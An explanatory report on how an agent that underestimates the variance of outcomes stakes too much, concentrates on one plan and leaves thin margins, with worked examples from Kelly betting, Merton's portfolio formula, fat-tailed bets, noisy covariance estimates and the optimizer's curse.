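# How an Agent That Underestimates Variance Comes to Make Reckless Plans

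## What it means for an agent to underestimate variance

An agent underestimates variance when it expects the results of its actions to stray from its forecast by less than they really do. The forecast can still be right on average. For example, a courier whose trips average 30 minutes may correctly plan on 30, but also believe that no trip takes longer than 35 when one in ten takes 50. The courier's expected range is then too narrow, and someone who relies on it will eventually miss a train. Psychologists call this overprecision, and control engineers, economists and AI researchers know versions of the same error in filters, investors and learned simulators. The error can lead an agent to stake too much, plan without a fallback, take irreversible steps too early and leave thin safety margins, but under some conditions it has no effect, and under others it makes the agent timid.

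### The planning agent

The textbook chapter *Planning with Uncertainty* assumes that a planning agent knows which actions it can carry out, can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes of each, and has utilities, numbers that express how much it prefers one outcome to another. The probabilities for each action, called its outcome distribution, come from a world model, the agent's internal predictor of what follows from the action. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to an early control system by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which one module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In current AI research a world model is usually a neural network, though a set of equations or a fund manager's sense of the market can do the same job.

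According to expected utility theory, the agent should then choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this theory as the prevailing account of rational choice.

$$EU(a)=\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

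An agent making a long plan cannot compare every possible course of action, so it searches for a good one. Some agents simulate candidate sequences of actions in the world model when they need to decide, and choose the best one. Others practise in the model beforehand and store the result as a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions.

A bad plan can come from any of these parts. A robot that knocks over a vase because nobody gave the vase a value may have predicted the fall accurately. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of how such systems fail, distinguishes missing objectives from inaccurate predictions for this reason. Reckless behaviour alone is therefore not enough to conclude that an agent's forecasts are too narrow.

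### Measuring the spread

The variance of an outcome is the average squared distance from its mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it has the same units as the outcome. In this report, k is the believed standard deviation divided by the true one. An agent with k = 1 estimates the spread correctly. The worked examples use k = 0.5. For instance, if the true standard deviation is 8, the agent believes it is 4, so its believed variance is 16, a quarter of the true variance of 64.

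If outcomes follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, an agent with k = 0.5 is 95% sure of a range that contains the outcome only about 67% of the time. The error grows quickly further from the mean, so the agent can be roughly right about ordinary outcomes and still badly underestimate the chance of rare bad ones. For example, a result at least 16 away from the mean, in either direction, occurs about once in 22 trials, but the agent expects it about once in 16,000.

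The spread has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world and remains however much data the agent has. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the agent's ignorance and shrinks with data. For a single action, the two variances add. Suppose chance contributes a variance of 16, and the agent's estimate of the mean has a variance of 48. The agent should plan with a variance of 64. If it treats its best estimate of the mean as the truth, which control theorists call certainty equivalence, it plans with 16. Then k = 0.5, even though the agent has measured the chance part perfectly. Moore (2022), in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, traces overprecision in general to a similar omission, the failure to consider all the ways one could be wrong.

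The boundary between chance and ignorance is less firm than the words suggest. A coin toss counts as chance until someone measures the coin's motion at release. After that, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out, the same uncertainty becomes a matter of knowledge. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats the boundary as the analyst's decision about where to stop refining the model. More data does not always reduce ignorance, either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty remains however much data an agent collects in operation, yet disappears after one observation of a different kind. For example, a robot that works only on dry floors could log a million hours without learning how its wheels grip on ice, but it would learn this in one morning on an icy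 floor.

Designers of learned world models often estimate the two parts with an ensemble, a set of neural networks each trained on a slightly different sample of the data. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) estimates the aleatoric part from the spread that each network predicts and the epistemic part from the disagreement between networks. The paper also shows the opposite error, overestimating variance. In a simulated one-dimensional random walk, a standard method drew one network at random for every step, which added the networks' disagreement to each step as if it were chance. The imagined paths spread much wider than the real ones, so k was above 1.

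Nobody can observe the true standard deviation of a one-off outcome, so in practice an agent's forecasts are judged by their track record. An agent is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 30% happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, want forecasts to be as sharp as possible subject to calibration, so a narrow forecast is good when knowledge supports it. In their main example, the mean changes randomly each day, and the outcome falls around it with a variance of 1. A forecaster who knows the day's mean can forecast with that variance. Another, who ignores the day's conditions and always forecasts the long-run mean with a variance of 2, is just as well calibrated but less useful.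 The first forecaster's distribution is narrower but not overprecise, because overprecision means holding an outcome distribution narrower than the evidence warrants.

### Too narrow, or wrong on average?

People use "overconfidence" to mean several different errors. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), distinguish three and illustrate them with a ten-question quiz. A student who thinks he got five answers right, but got three, has overestimated his score. A student who thinks hers was the best score in the class, when half the class did better, has overplaced herself. If a hundred students are each at least 90% sure they scored below 5, but twenty of them scored above 5, their judgments are overprecise. In terms of distributions, overestimation means the mean is too high, and overprecision means the variance is too low. A student can be overprecise without overestimating,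 for example by being far too sure of having done badly. Moore and Healy classify roughly 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence as studies of overestimation and 31% as studies of overprecision, so a finding of "overconfidence" often isn't evidence about variance.

The two errors can be separated by recording how far each of many comparable forecasts missed. The average miss is the bias, and the standard deviation of the misses is the true spread, the denominator of k. A forecaster who is always one unit too high has a bias of 1 but may have a perfect k. Gneiting and colleagues also describe a forecaster who is randomly one unit too high or one unit too low and announces a variance of 1 around each forecast. This forecaster's misses average zero but have a variance of 2, which gives a k of about 0.71, because errors in the centre that the forecaster doesn't allow for are measured as overprecision.

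Values of k near one half are plausible. Moore and Healy report that people's 90% confidence intervals contain the right answer less than half the time. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs are Overconfident* that the 99% intervals of several language models contained it 65% of the time. If the errors were normal and unbiased, both figures would imply a k of roughly 0.4 or below.

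Underestimating variance can't be separated from misjudging the mean when the only possible outcomes are success and failure. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the success probability p fixes both the mean, which is p, and the variance, which is p(1 − p), so no one can narrow the distribution without changing its mean. Moore and Healy illustrate this with a quiz item that asks whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Being too sure of the answer is the same as overestimating one's chance of being right. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives a planning example in which one action succeeds half the time and the world model estimates this correctly. If the model overestimates a second action's success rate by ten percentage points, predicting 55% when the true rate is 45%, the agent wrongly ranks the second action above the first, and it is impossible to tell whether overprecision or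 a wrong mean misled it.

Tests that record only whether an agent passed or failed a task share this problem. Moore and Healy's alternative is to ask about performance over a set of items. Suppose an agent faces ten tasks with a 60% chance of success at each, and so expects six successes. If the tasks succeed or fail independently, the standard deviation of the total is about 1.5. If all ten depend on one shared condition, such as whether a password works, the agent gets ten successes or none, and the standard deviation is about 4.9. An agent that assumes independence in the second case has the right average but a k of about 0.3.

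### When the spread makes no difference

If utility is linear in the outcome, so that u(x) = a + bx, then expected utility is a plus b times the mean and doesn't depend on the standard deviation. An agent that maximises average profit will choose a project with a mean of 10 over one with a mean of 9 whether it thinks the standard deviations are 4, 8 or 80, so k has no effect on its choice. Any argument that overprecision makes an agent reckless therefore has to rely on some departure from this baseline.

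In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, the usual objective is the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. That objective is linear in the sum, so the spread of the total reward doesn't by itself affect which plan the agent prefers. Being too certain about the state of the world still matters wherever reward depends on the state in a nonlinear way, which it generally does. For example, a robot arm that closes a centimetre too far to the left drops the cup, and an equal error to the right on another attempt doesn't make up for the loss.

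An error can also have no effect on the decision. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) built a small grid world in which an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the world's twelve variables, including a colour and the position of a wandering distractor, are irrelevant to the task. When Wang and colleagues added noise to the model's predictions of irrelevant variables, the agent still succeeded 97% of the time. When the noise was mostly on the relevant variables, the agent succeeded 37% of the time, though the total prediction error was within 1% of the other model's. Even on relevant variables, noise of less than half a cell did no harm, because the planner rounded positions to the nearest cell. The experiment tested noisy predictions rather than narrow ones, but the same should hold for k, so a wrong spread should do no harm if the choice does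 not depend on the variable it describes.

### How spread enters a choice, and which way it pushes

Variance affects decisions in several ways, most plainly through curved utility. If a second million is worth less to the agent than the first, a wide gamble is worth less than a narrow one with the same mean. This discount grows roughly with the variance, so an agent with k = 0.5 applies only about a quarter of it and stakes too much. Variance also affects the chance of crossing a threshold, above all one that means ruin, as when a fund goes bankrupt or a robot falls off a ledge. An agent that compares many plans using noisy estimates tends to pick one whose estimate is too high, and if it thinks its estimates are precise, it won't correct for this. When the search finds a plan that scores well because the world model is wrong about it, researchers call this model exploitation. Waiting for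 information has value only if the information might change the decision, and an overprecise agent expects to learn little. Finally, an agent may be unsure how strongly its own actions work, in which case acting more forcefully also widens the spread of results. An agent that underestimates this uncertainty tends to act too forcefully.

Such mistakes show up in people's choices. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* measures overprecision by how people adjust their estimates when an error in one direction is worse than an error in the other. A sensible person shifts their estimate towards the less harmful error, and shifts it further the less they know. The people studied shifted their estimates too little, given how much they actually knew.

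Overprecision can make an agent more cautious instead of bolder. Suppose a ticket costs 5 and pays 100 if a normally distributed result with a mean of 0 exceeds 10. The true standard deviation is 8, so 10 is 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance of exceeding it is about 10.6%. The ticket is worth 10.6 on average, so an agent that cares only about average money should buy it. With k = 0.5, the agent believes the standard deviation is 4, which puts 10 at 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. It estimates the chance of winning at 0.6%, values the ticket at 0.6 and refuses to buy it. The agent has the correct mean for the result, but it underestimates the average payoff because its distribution is too narrow.

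Let the same agent sell the ticket instead of buying it, and the identical mistake makes it reckless.

| Bet | True chance of paying out | Chance at k = 0.5 | True average gain | Believed average gain | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 5, receive 100 if the result exceeds 10 | 10.6% | 0.6% | +5.6 | −4.4 | Refuses a good bet |
| Receive 5, pay 100 if the result exceeds 10 | 10.6% | 0.6% | −5.6 | +4.4 | Accepts a bad bet |
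| Pay 45, receive 100 if the result exceeds 0 | 50% | 50% | +5 | +5 | Accepts a good bet |

Halving the believed standard deviation doubles the distance to the line, measured in believed standard deviations. This pushes every estimated chance away from one half, so unlikely events seem even less likely and likely ones even more likely. The agent therefore gives up too easily when success lies in the tail, and takes too much risk when disaster lies there. If the line is exactly at the mean, k has no effect on the estimate. The error also does no harm when it leaves the decision unchanged. For the long-shot ticket, a buyer with k = 0.5 makes the same decision as a buyer with k = 1 at any price below 0.6 or above 10.6.

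## Theory: how large a stake the agent takes

An agent that can only take or refuse a bet of fixed size may choose correctly even if it misjudges the variance. But most agents also choose the size, as when an investor decides what share of a fund to put into one company, or a laboratory decides how much of its budget to spend on one method. When the size can vary continuously, even a small error in the agent's estimate of the variance can change how much it stakes, and an underestimate changes the stake more than an equally large overestimate.

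### The formula for the stake

The simplest version is a gambling problem from *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956). A gambler hears the results of games over a private wire while he can still bet at the original odds. The wire is right with probability q and wrong with probability p = 1 − q. Bets pay even money, and the gambler stakes the same fraction f of his capital each time. Staking everything maximises his average capital, which grows by a factor of 2q per bet. But he then loses everything the first time the wire is wrong, so if he keeps betting indefinitely, he goes broke with probability one. The average is high only because of the increasingly rare cases in which the wire has never been wrong.

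Kelly therefore looked at the rate of growth. A win multiplies capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so in the long run the logarithm of capital grows per bet by

$$G(f)=q\log(1+f)+p\log(1-f)$$

The long-run growth rate of the gambler's capital is largest when he stakes a fraction f = q − p of it on each bet, where q is the probability that the wire is right and p the probability that it is wrong. If the wire is right 60% of the time, he should stake 20% of his capital, and it then grows by about 2% per bet. With probability one, he eventually gets ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stays ahead.

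Kelly uses the logarithm because the logarithms of successive multipliers add up and the law of large numbers applies to sums, not because of how much the gambler enjoys money. If the gambler can bet only one dollar a week and cannot reinvest his winnings, he should maximise the average instead. This is the linear case, in which k has no effect.

A bet with two outcomes has no separate variance to misjudge, so the effect of k only appears with a range of returns. Let m be the average yearly return on a risky asset, s its standard deviation and r the return on a safe asset. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, divides time into ever smaller steps and obtains the growth rate

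$$g(f)=r+f(m-r)-\tfrac{1}{2}f^2s^2$$

The middle term is the extra return on the money staked, and the last term is the growth lost to fluctuation. For example, a 20% gain followed by a 20% loss leaves 96% of the original sum, a loss of about 2% per step, which is half of 0.2 squared. Doubling the stake doubles the extra return but quadruples the growth lost to fluctuation. Growth is fastest when f = (m − r)/s², the continuous form of the Kelly criterion.

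Merton (1969), in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty*, solved the problem for an investor who also spends from the fund over a lifetime. The investor's relative risk aversion, A, is constant. It measures how fast extra money loses its value to the investor as wealth grows, and A = 1 corresponds to logarithmic utility. The best share of wealth to hold in the risky asset is

$$f^*=\frac{m-r}{A\,s^2}$$

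whatever the investor's age or wealth. Kelly's criterion is the case A = 1. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that it maximises expected utility only for people with logarithmic utility, which Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, accepts while defending its use. The dispute hardly matters here, because the variance is in the denominator for every A above zero.

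### What a narrow forecast costs

Suppose an agent knows m and r but believes that the standard deviation is ks. It puts k²s² in the denominator, so it multiplies the right stake by c = 1/k². The world still charges for fluctuation at the true variance. Putting the stake cf* into the growth formula for A = 1 gives

$$\frac{g(cf^*)-r}{g(f^*)-r}=2c-c^2$$

The left side is the agent's growth above the safe return, as a share of the most it could have achieved. The right side depends only on k. The same expression holds for other values of A if we multiply the term subtracted for fluctuation in the growth formula by A. The formula then gives the growth rate that the agent would accept for certain instead of the gamble.

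If the average excess return, m − r, is 5% a year and the true standard deviation is 20%, the right stake for an agent with A = 1 is 0.05/0.04, or 1.25 times its wealth, so it borrows a quarter of its wealth to invest. Its wealth then grows about 3.1% a year faster than it would in a safe account. An agent with k = 0.5 believes the standard deviation is 10%, so it stakes 0.05/0.01, or 5 times its wealth.

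| k | Believed standard deviation | Stake, as a multiple of wealth | Excess growth expected | Excess growth obtained | Share of best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 5.00 | +12.5% | −25.0% | −800% |
| 0.71 | 14.1% | 2.50 | +6.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 1.95 | +4.9% | +2.1% | 68% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 1.54 | +3.9% | +3.0% | 94% |
| 1 | 20% | 1.25 | +3.1% | +3.1% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 0.56 | +1.4% | +2.2% | 69% |
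| 2 | 40% | 0.31 | +0.8% | +1.4% | 44% |

The agent expects to do better as its forecast narrows, but it actually does worse. Underestimating the standard deviation by a tenth (k = 0.9) reduces its gain only slightly. At k ≈ 0.71 it loses the whole benefit of a good investment, and at k = 0.5 it loses eight times as much as it could have gained.

The agent with k = 0.5 correctly predicts that after ten years, its average wealth over all possible histories will be about 12 times that of the safe account. But it expects a median of 3.5 times the safe account, and the actual median is only 8% of the safe account. A few enormous fortunes raise the average, while in most histories the agent ends up close to ruin.

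Thorp also gives a formula for the chance that wealth ever falls to a fraction x of its starting level. For A = 1 and a safe return of zero, the chance is x raised to the power 2/c − 1, and this exponent equals 2k² − 1. An agent with k = 1 therefore has a 50% chance of losing half its wealth at some point. With k = 0.8 the chance is 82%, and with k at about 0.71 or below the agent is certain to lose half its wealth eventually.

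An agent that stakes the right amount can still lose most of its money, so a large loss alone doesn't prove that it misjudged the variance. Ziemba describes a simulation in which a gambler made 700 bets, each with an average gain of 14% on the money staked, and sized every bet by Kelly's rule using the true odds. In the worst of 1,000 runs, a starting sum of 1,000 shrank to 18.

Errors in k of this size are easy to make with real data. Thorp works through an example with Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, assuming an average return of 20%, a standard deviation of 15% and a safe return of 6%. The formula gives a stake of 6.22 times wealth and growth of about 50% a year. He then notes that the analyst Art Quaife had measured a standard deviation of 24% for 1980–1997, and invites the reader to redo the calculation. If Quaife's figure is correct, the right stake is 2.43, an agent relying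 on 15% has k = 0.625, and its wealth shrinks by about 18% a year. Thorp himself advises against a stake of 6.22, though his reason is that prices can jump. The S&P 500 index fell 23% in a single day in October 1987, and at a stake of 6.22 a fall of about 16% wipes out the agent's wealth.

Knowing the formula doesn't guarantee safety. Merton co-founded the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which collapsed in 1998, a year after he won the Nobel prize (The Economist, *Robert Merton and the effect of time on portfolio choice*, 2019).

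### Why the two errors are so unequal

If the agent stakes c times the best stake f*, its loss as a share of the best value is (c − 1)². This loss is symmetric in the stake, so staking half of f* too much loses exactly as much as staking half of f* too little. Underestimating and overestimating the spread have unequal effects because of the earlier step, where the agent turns its believed spread into a stake.

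The stake is inversely proportional to the square of the believed spread, so halving the believed spread adds three times f* to the stake, while doubling it removes only three quarters of f*. Squaring these errors gives losses of 9 and 0.56, a ratio of 16. In general, an agent that believes the spread is k times its true value loses 1/k⁴ times as much as one that believes it is 1/k times its true value. An agent that overstates the variance can at worst stake nothing and give up the whole gain, but one that understates it can overstake without limit as long as someone will lend to it.

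Gamblers have long guarded against overbetting. In 1994, Thorp tested a sports-betting system for 101 days with a bankroll of $50,000, and it made $123,000. He deliberately used conservative estimates of the system's advantage because overbetting costs much more than underbetting.

That precaution concerned the mean, which also strongly affects the stake. If the true excess return is half the estimate, the agent stakes twice the right amount and its excess growth is zero, just as at k = 0.71. The mean is also harder to estimate than the variance. With a standard deviation of 20%, it takes 25 years of returns to estimate the mean yearly return with a standard error of four percentage points, while frequent observations over a much shorter period can reveal the variance. Many oversized stakes in markets may therefore come from overestimating the mean rather than underestimating the variance.

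The size of a stake is also weak evidence about taste for risk, because the stake depends on A and k only through the product Ak². In the worked example, an agent with A = 4 and k = 0.5 stakes 1.25 times its wealth, the same as an agent with A = 1 and k = 1. Its wealth grows at the fastest possible rate, though it takes four times as much risk as it should by its own cautious standards. A high A therefore gives some protection against a narrow forecast. Fractional Kelly betting, staking only a fixed fraction of Kelly's amount, works in the same way.

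### When the variance itself is uncertain

In practice the agent has only an estimate of the variance, and treating that estimate as exact makes its stakes too large on average, even if the estimate is equally likely to err by the same amount in either direction. For example, an estimate of half the true variance doubles the stake, but an estimate of one and a half times the true variance reduces it by only a third. *Optimal Betting* (Hakobyan and Lototsky, 2025) cites a proof by Han, Yu and Mathew that Kelly stakes computed from estimates in this way exceed the true ones on average when the logarithms of returns are normally distributed.

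The effect shrinks as the agent gets more data. Suppose returns are normal and the agent knows the mean but uses the usual unbiased estimate of the variance. On average, an agent with ten observations takes a stake that is 29% too large and keeps only 26% of the best value. With thirty observations, the stake is 7% too large and the agent keeps 90%.

An agent with A = 1 can account for doubt about the variance by simply planning with the average of the variances it considers possible. Suppose it thinks that standard deviations of 10% and 30% are equally likely. The average standard deviation is 20%, which corresponds to a variance of 0.04, but the average variance is 0.05. With an excess return of 5%, using the average variance lowers the stake only moderately, from 1.25 times wealth to 1.0.

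For agents with A above 1, the effect can be far more drastic. If the agent holds a fixed stake for a fixed time, the utility lost to fluctuation grows exponentially with the variance. After a few normal observations and without firm prior knowledge, the probability of a very large variance falls only as a power of that variance, which is too slow to offset the exponential growth. Expected utility is therefore minus infinity for every stake except zero, however good the average return.

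This is one case of a wider problem. Geweke (2001), in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility*, showed that with constant relative risk aversion, small changes in the assumed distribution or in prior information can determine whether expected utility exists at all. It exists if the logarithm of wealth follows a normal distribution, but not if it follows Student's t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with fatter tails that statisticians use when they have to estimate the variance from the data. Yet the two curves can look almost the same near the centre, where nearly all the data are.

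*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) applies the idea to a whole society. The uncertain quantity is a multiplier that converts greenhouse gases into warming. As a deliberately crude estimate, Weitzman puts the chance that a doubling of greenhouse gases eventually warms the world by more than 10°C at 5%, and the chance of more than 20°C at 1%. No one has observed such warming, so data cannot determine its probability precisely, and the forecast keeps a fat tail even after society learns from the data. Weitzman proved that one more unit of future consumption then has infinite expected value, for any utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above some positive level. He called this result the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it implies that society should give up nearly everything today to secure a little more consumption in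 the worst futures.

Weitzman didn't recommend that. He restored a finite answer by adding a parameter that resembles the value of a statistical life, applied to civilisation as a whole. The best policy then depends heavily on this parameter. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and preferences. He agreed that tail events need careful analysis, but found no universal rule for when cost–benefit analysis stops working. Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2013), in *Economics meets statistics*, objected that the theorem combines an incompatible utility function and distribution. They derived utility functions that keep the answer finite under fat tails, and reported that the resulting climate policies change little when the inputs change slightly.

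The critics are right that a stake of exactly zero depends on an extreme assumption. The result no longer holds if ruin is only finitely bad, or if the agent can rule out variances above some limit. But the best stake then depends on where the agent sets the limit, which it can't determine from the data it used to estimate the variance. An agent that plans with a single best estimate of the variance doesn't consider this limit, and it stakes 1.25 times its wealth when a defensible stake might be a small fraction of that.

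### Samples that miss the tail

Fat tails can make an agent overstake even when its mean and variance are both correct. Hsieh and Barmish (2017), in *On Kelly Betting*, consider a bet that gains 15% of the stake with probability 0.95 and loses 95% of it otherwise. Dividing the mean by the variance gives a stake of 1.65 times wealth, but the stake that maximises growth is 0.67 times wealth. At 1.65, the first loss, which comes after 20 bets on average, exceeds the agent's wealth. This formula is accurate only when each gain or loss is small compared with wealth, so k = 1 does not guarantee a safe stake if rare, large losses make up much of the variance.

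An agent that learns from samples may never have seen those losses. *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative* (Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner, 2017) compares bets based on the true distribution with bets based on samples drawn from it, and finds many cases in which the sample-based bets are much larger. In the paper's simplest example, a bet usually wins an amount equal to the stake, but rarely loses x times the stake. An agent that knows this can't safely stake more than 1/x of its wealth. If x is 100, the limit is 1%, however unlikely the loss. If the loss has a probability of 0.001, a sample of 50 bets has only a 5% chance of containing one. An agent whose sample contains only wins concludes that it should stake everything.

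Hsieh and colleagues side with the agent that uses the sample, considering the bet excellent by common sense and the theoretical limit of 1% far too cautious. They support this with more realistic cases. For normally distributed returns on a single bet, the theory allows no stake, because an extremely unlikely return could bankrupt the bettor whatever the stake. Using a million samples from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, they obtained stakes of about 20% of wealth when the mean was 1 and about 90% when the mean was 4. With 110,000 price changes in Apple shares from one day in December 2015, they obtained 82%, almost exactly the mean divided by the variance.

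The same results can be read as showing overprecision. In the first example, the agent that has seen 50 wins believes the standard deviation is zero, so k = 0, while the true standard deviation is about 3.2 times the stake. It also estimates the average gain at 1, when it is actually 0.9. If it keeps staking all its wealth, it has an even chance of meeting the loss within about 690 bets, and the loss is a hundred times its wealth. The agent that knows the true distribution stakes 0.9% of its wealth, and its wealth grows by about 0.66% per bet, or roughly a hundredfold over 700 bets.

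Which reading is right depends on how rare the missing outcome is compared with the number of bets the agent will make. For the normal distribution, a 90% stake bankrupts the agent about once in six million bets when the mean is 4, and a 20% stake does so about once in a billion when the mean is 1. Refusing to bet at such odds is too cautious for nearly any agent, so Hsieh and colleagues have a good case against the theory here. Their objection fails in the example with 50 samples, because the loss is built into the problem and an agent that keeps betting will almost certainly suffer it. The Apple data are harder to judge because they cover less than five hours of trading. That is enough to establish how much the price moves between trades, but it includes no overnight fall or crash, so it is little help in estimating the risk of holding the shares for a year.

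## Theory: why the agent concentrates on one plan

An investor with several risky assets has to decide how to divide money among them, as well as how much to hold in total. Similarly, a laboratory divides its budget among methods, and a rescue team divides its people among routes. An agent that thinks it knows how each option will turn out sees little reason to follow the standard advice to spread its resources.

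### What spreading a stake achieves

Suppose two assets have the same average return, each with a standard deviation of 20%, and their returns are uncorrelated. An investor who splits the money evenly gets the same average return with a standard deviation of 14.1%, because a bad year for one asset often coincides with a decent year for the other. With an even split across n such assets, the standard deviation falls to 20% divided by √n. Diversification therefore reduces the spread without lowering the average return, and it is worth more to an agent that believes the spread is larger.

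Now suppose the first asset returns one percentage point more per year than the second. An agent that invests exactly its whole wealth, and has the relative risk aversion A of the stake formula, should put this share into the better asset:

$$w=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{m_1-m_2}{2As^2}$$

For A = 1 and s = 20%, the right share for the first asset is 62.5%. An agent with k = 0.5 for both assets divides by a quarter of the true variance, so it puts 100% in the first asset. The first asset is better, but only slightly, and the agent gives up the second entirely. This lowers its growth by 0.56 percentage points a year compared with the right split, while an even split would lower it by only 0.06.

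### Unequal errors and missed correlations

An agent can also concentrate its money when the assets are equally good, if it misjudges one more than the other. Suppose two uncorrelated assets have the same mean and a true standard deviation of 20%, but the agent believes that one has a standard deviation of 10%. The least risky mix holds each asset in inverse proportion to its variance, so the agent puts 80% of its money into the one it has misjudged. It expects the mix to have a standard deviation of 8.9%, but the true figure is 16.5%, higher than the 14.1% of an even split.

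Missed correlations have a different effect: the agent believes it has spread its stake when it hasn't. If n projects have the same standard deviation and every pair has correlation ρ, their average result varies as much as the average of this many independent projects:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.3, 25 projects reduce variance only as much as 25/8.2, or about 3, independent projects would. Adding more projects of the same kind cannot raise this number above 1/0.3, or about 3.3. An agent that assumes independence expects the standard deviation of the average to be 20% of a single project's, but it is actually 57%, so k, the ratio of the expected figure to the true one, is about 0.35. If the agent then uses the stake formula, its total stake is 8.2 times too large.

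Such an agent also undervalues a project that is independent of the ones it already has. Suppose it finds a 26th project with the same mean and standard deviation as the others but uncorrelated with them. To minimise the variance, it should put about 25% of its money there, but it puts in 4%, the same as for each of the others, because it thinks all 26 are independent. Twenty-five drug candidates based on one theory of a disease may be little more than a single plan, and an agent that doesn't recognise this has no reason to look for a second theory.

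### How optimisation narrows the forecast

In these examples the agent started with a wrong belief. But an agent can also reach k = 0.5 from estimates that are all correct on average, by choosing the portfolio that looks safest.

In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz posed the problem of finding the portfolio weights that achieve a given average return with the least variance. The minimum-variance portfolio is the simpler case without a target return. To find it for 100 assets, an agent must estimate 100 variances and 4,950 covariances, which measure how each pair of assets moves together. With 200 daily returns per asset, some of these estimates will be too low by chance. The program that searches for the best weights then gives more weight to combinations of assets whose returns happened to vary little during those 200 days.

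Pafka and Kondor (2002), in *Noisy Covariance Matrices and Portfolio Optimization II*, measured the effect with artificial returns, for which they knew the true covariances. For N assets and T observations, when both are large, the predicted standard deviation is √(1 − N/T) times that of the best possible portfolio. The true standard deviation of the chosen portfolio is 1/√(1 − N/T) times that of the best possible one. Dividing the second by the first gives

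$$\frac{\text{true standard deviation}}{\text{predicted standard deviation}}=\frac{1}{1-N/T}$$

With 100 assets and 200 observations (k = 0.5), the agent predicts 0.71 times the lowest achievable risk but gets 1.41 times, which is double its prediction. With 500 assets and 750 observations, the formula gives an actual risk 3 times the predicted risk, and the simulations averaged 3.00 times.

El Karoui (2010), in *High-dimensionality effects in the Markowitz problem and other quadratic programs*, explains the mechanism with a case in which all assets are independent and have a variance of 1. Every combination of them, scaled to the same overall size, also has a variance of 1. But in a sample of T observations of N assets, the combination with the lowest measured variance appears to have a variance of about (1 − √(N/T))², or 0.09 when N is half of T. The optimiser puts extra weight on it, although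 it is no safer than any other. El Karoui proves that the optimiser's estimate of the lowest achievable variance is roughly 1 − N/T times the true value when returns are normal, and lower still when they have heavier tails. *Financial Applications of Random Matrix Theory* (2009) gives the same formulas for any true pattern of correlations, as long as returns are independent from day to day and their distribution doesn't change. *Cleaning large correlation matrices* (2016) points out that as N approaches T, the predicted risk falls to zero while the true risk grows without limit.

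The search causes the error. When Pafka and Kondor fixed equal weights in advance and used the same kind of noisy data only to measure the portfolio's risk, their measurements were right on average and typically within 7% of the true risk, even with 100 assets and 100 observations. With the same amount of data, an optimiser would find a portfolio that appeared to have no risk.

Real share prices behave similarly. Pafka and Kondor chose minimum-variance portfolios from four groups of 100 large American companies, using 600 days of returns, and tested them on the next 600 days. The actual risk was 1.36 times the predicted risk, compared with a theoretical ratio of 1.2. When they used alternate days for choosing and testing, so that both samples covered the same period, the ratio fell to 1.22. Selection therefore accounted for most of the error, and changes in the market accounted for much of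 the rest.

Noisy data often distort the risk forecast more than the portfolio. An earlier paper by the pair, *Noisy Covariance Matrices and Portfolio Optimization*, found that a portfolio chosen from noisy data is typically only 5–15% riskier than the best one. The main danger in such cases is that the agent borrows because the predicted risk is low. But when data are scarce, the portfolio also becomes concentrated. With 100 independent, equally risky assets and 110 observations, the formula implies that the optimised portfolio is as risky as one split evenly among nine of them.

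Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, complained that optimisers tend to maximise the effects of errors in their inputs. As the book chapter *Error Maximization* explains, optimisers put too much money into assets for which the investor has overestimated returns or underestimated standard deviations and correlations. Kritzman (2006) called the idea of "error maximization" hype, and Michaud's *Comment* (2019) defends it. The sceptics have a point when assets are close substitutes, because an error can then move most of the money from one to another and barely change the result. An error matters more when the misjudged asset is unlike the rest.

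### The optimizer's curse

Selection distorts estimates of the average in the same way. Suppose an agent estimates the value of several plans, each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, and the agent picks the plan with the highest estimate. That estimate is probably too high, so the plan will usually turn out worse than estimated. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

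*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook calculation for plans that all have the same true value. The average disappointment is 0.85 times the standard deviation of the errors with three plans, and about twice the standard deviation with 30. The effect weakens if the plans' true values differ, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three plans spaced one standard deviation apart, they originally gave an average disappointment of 0.22 standard deviations, which they corrected to 0.54 in 2007.

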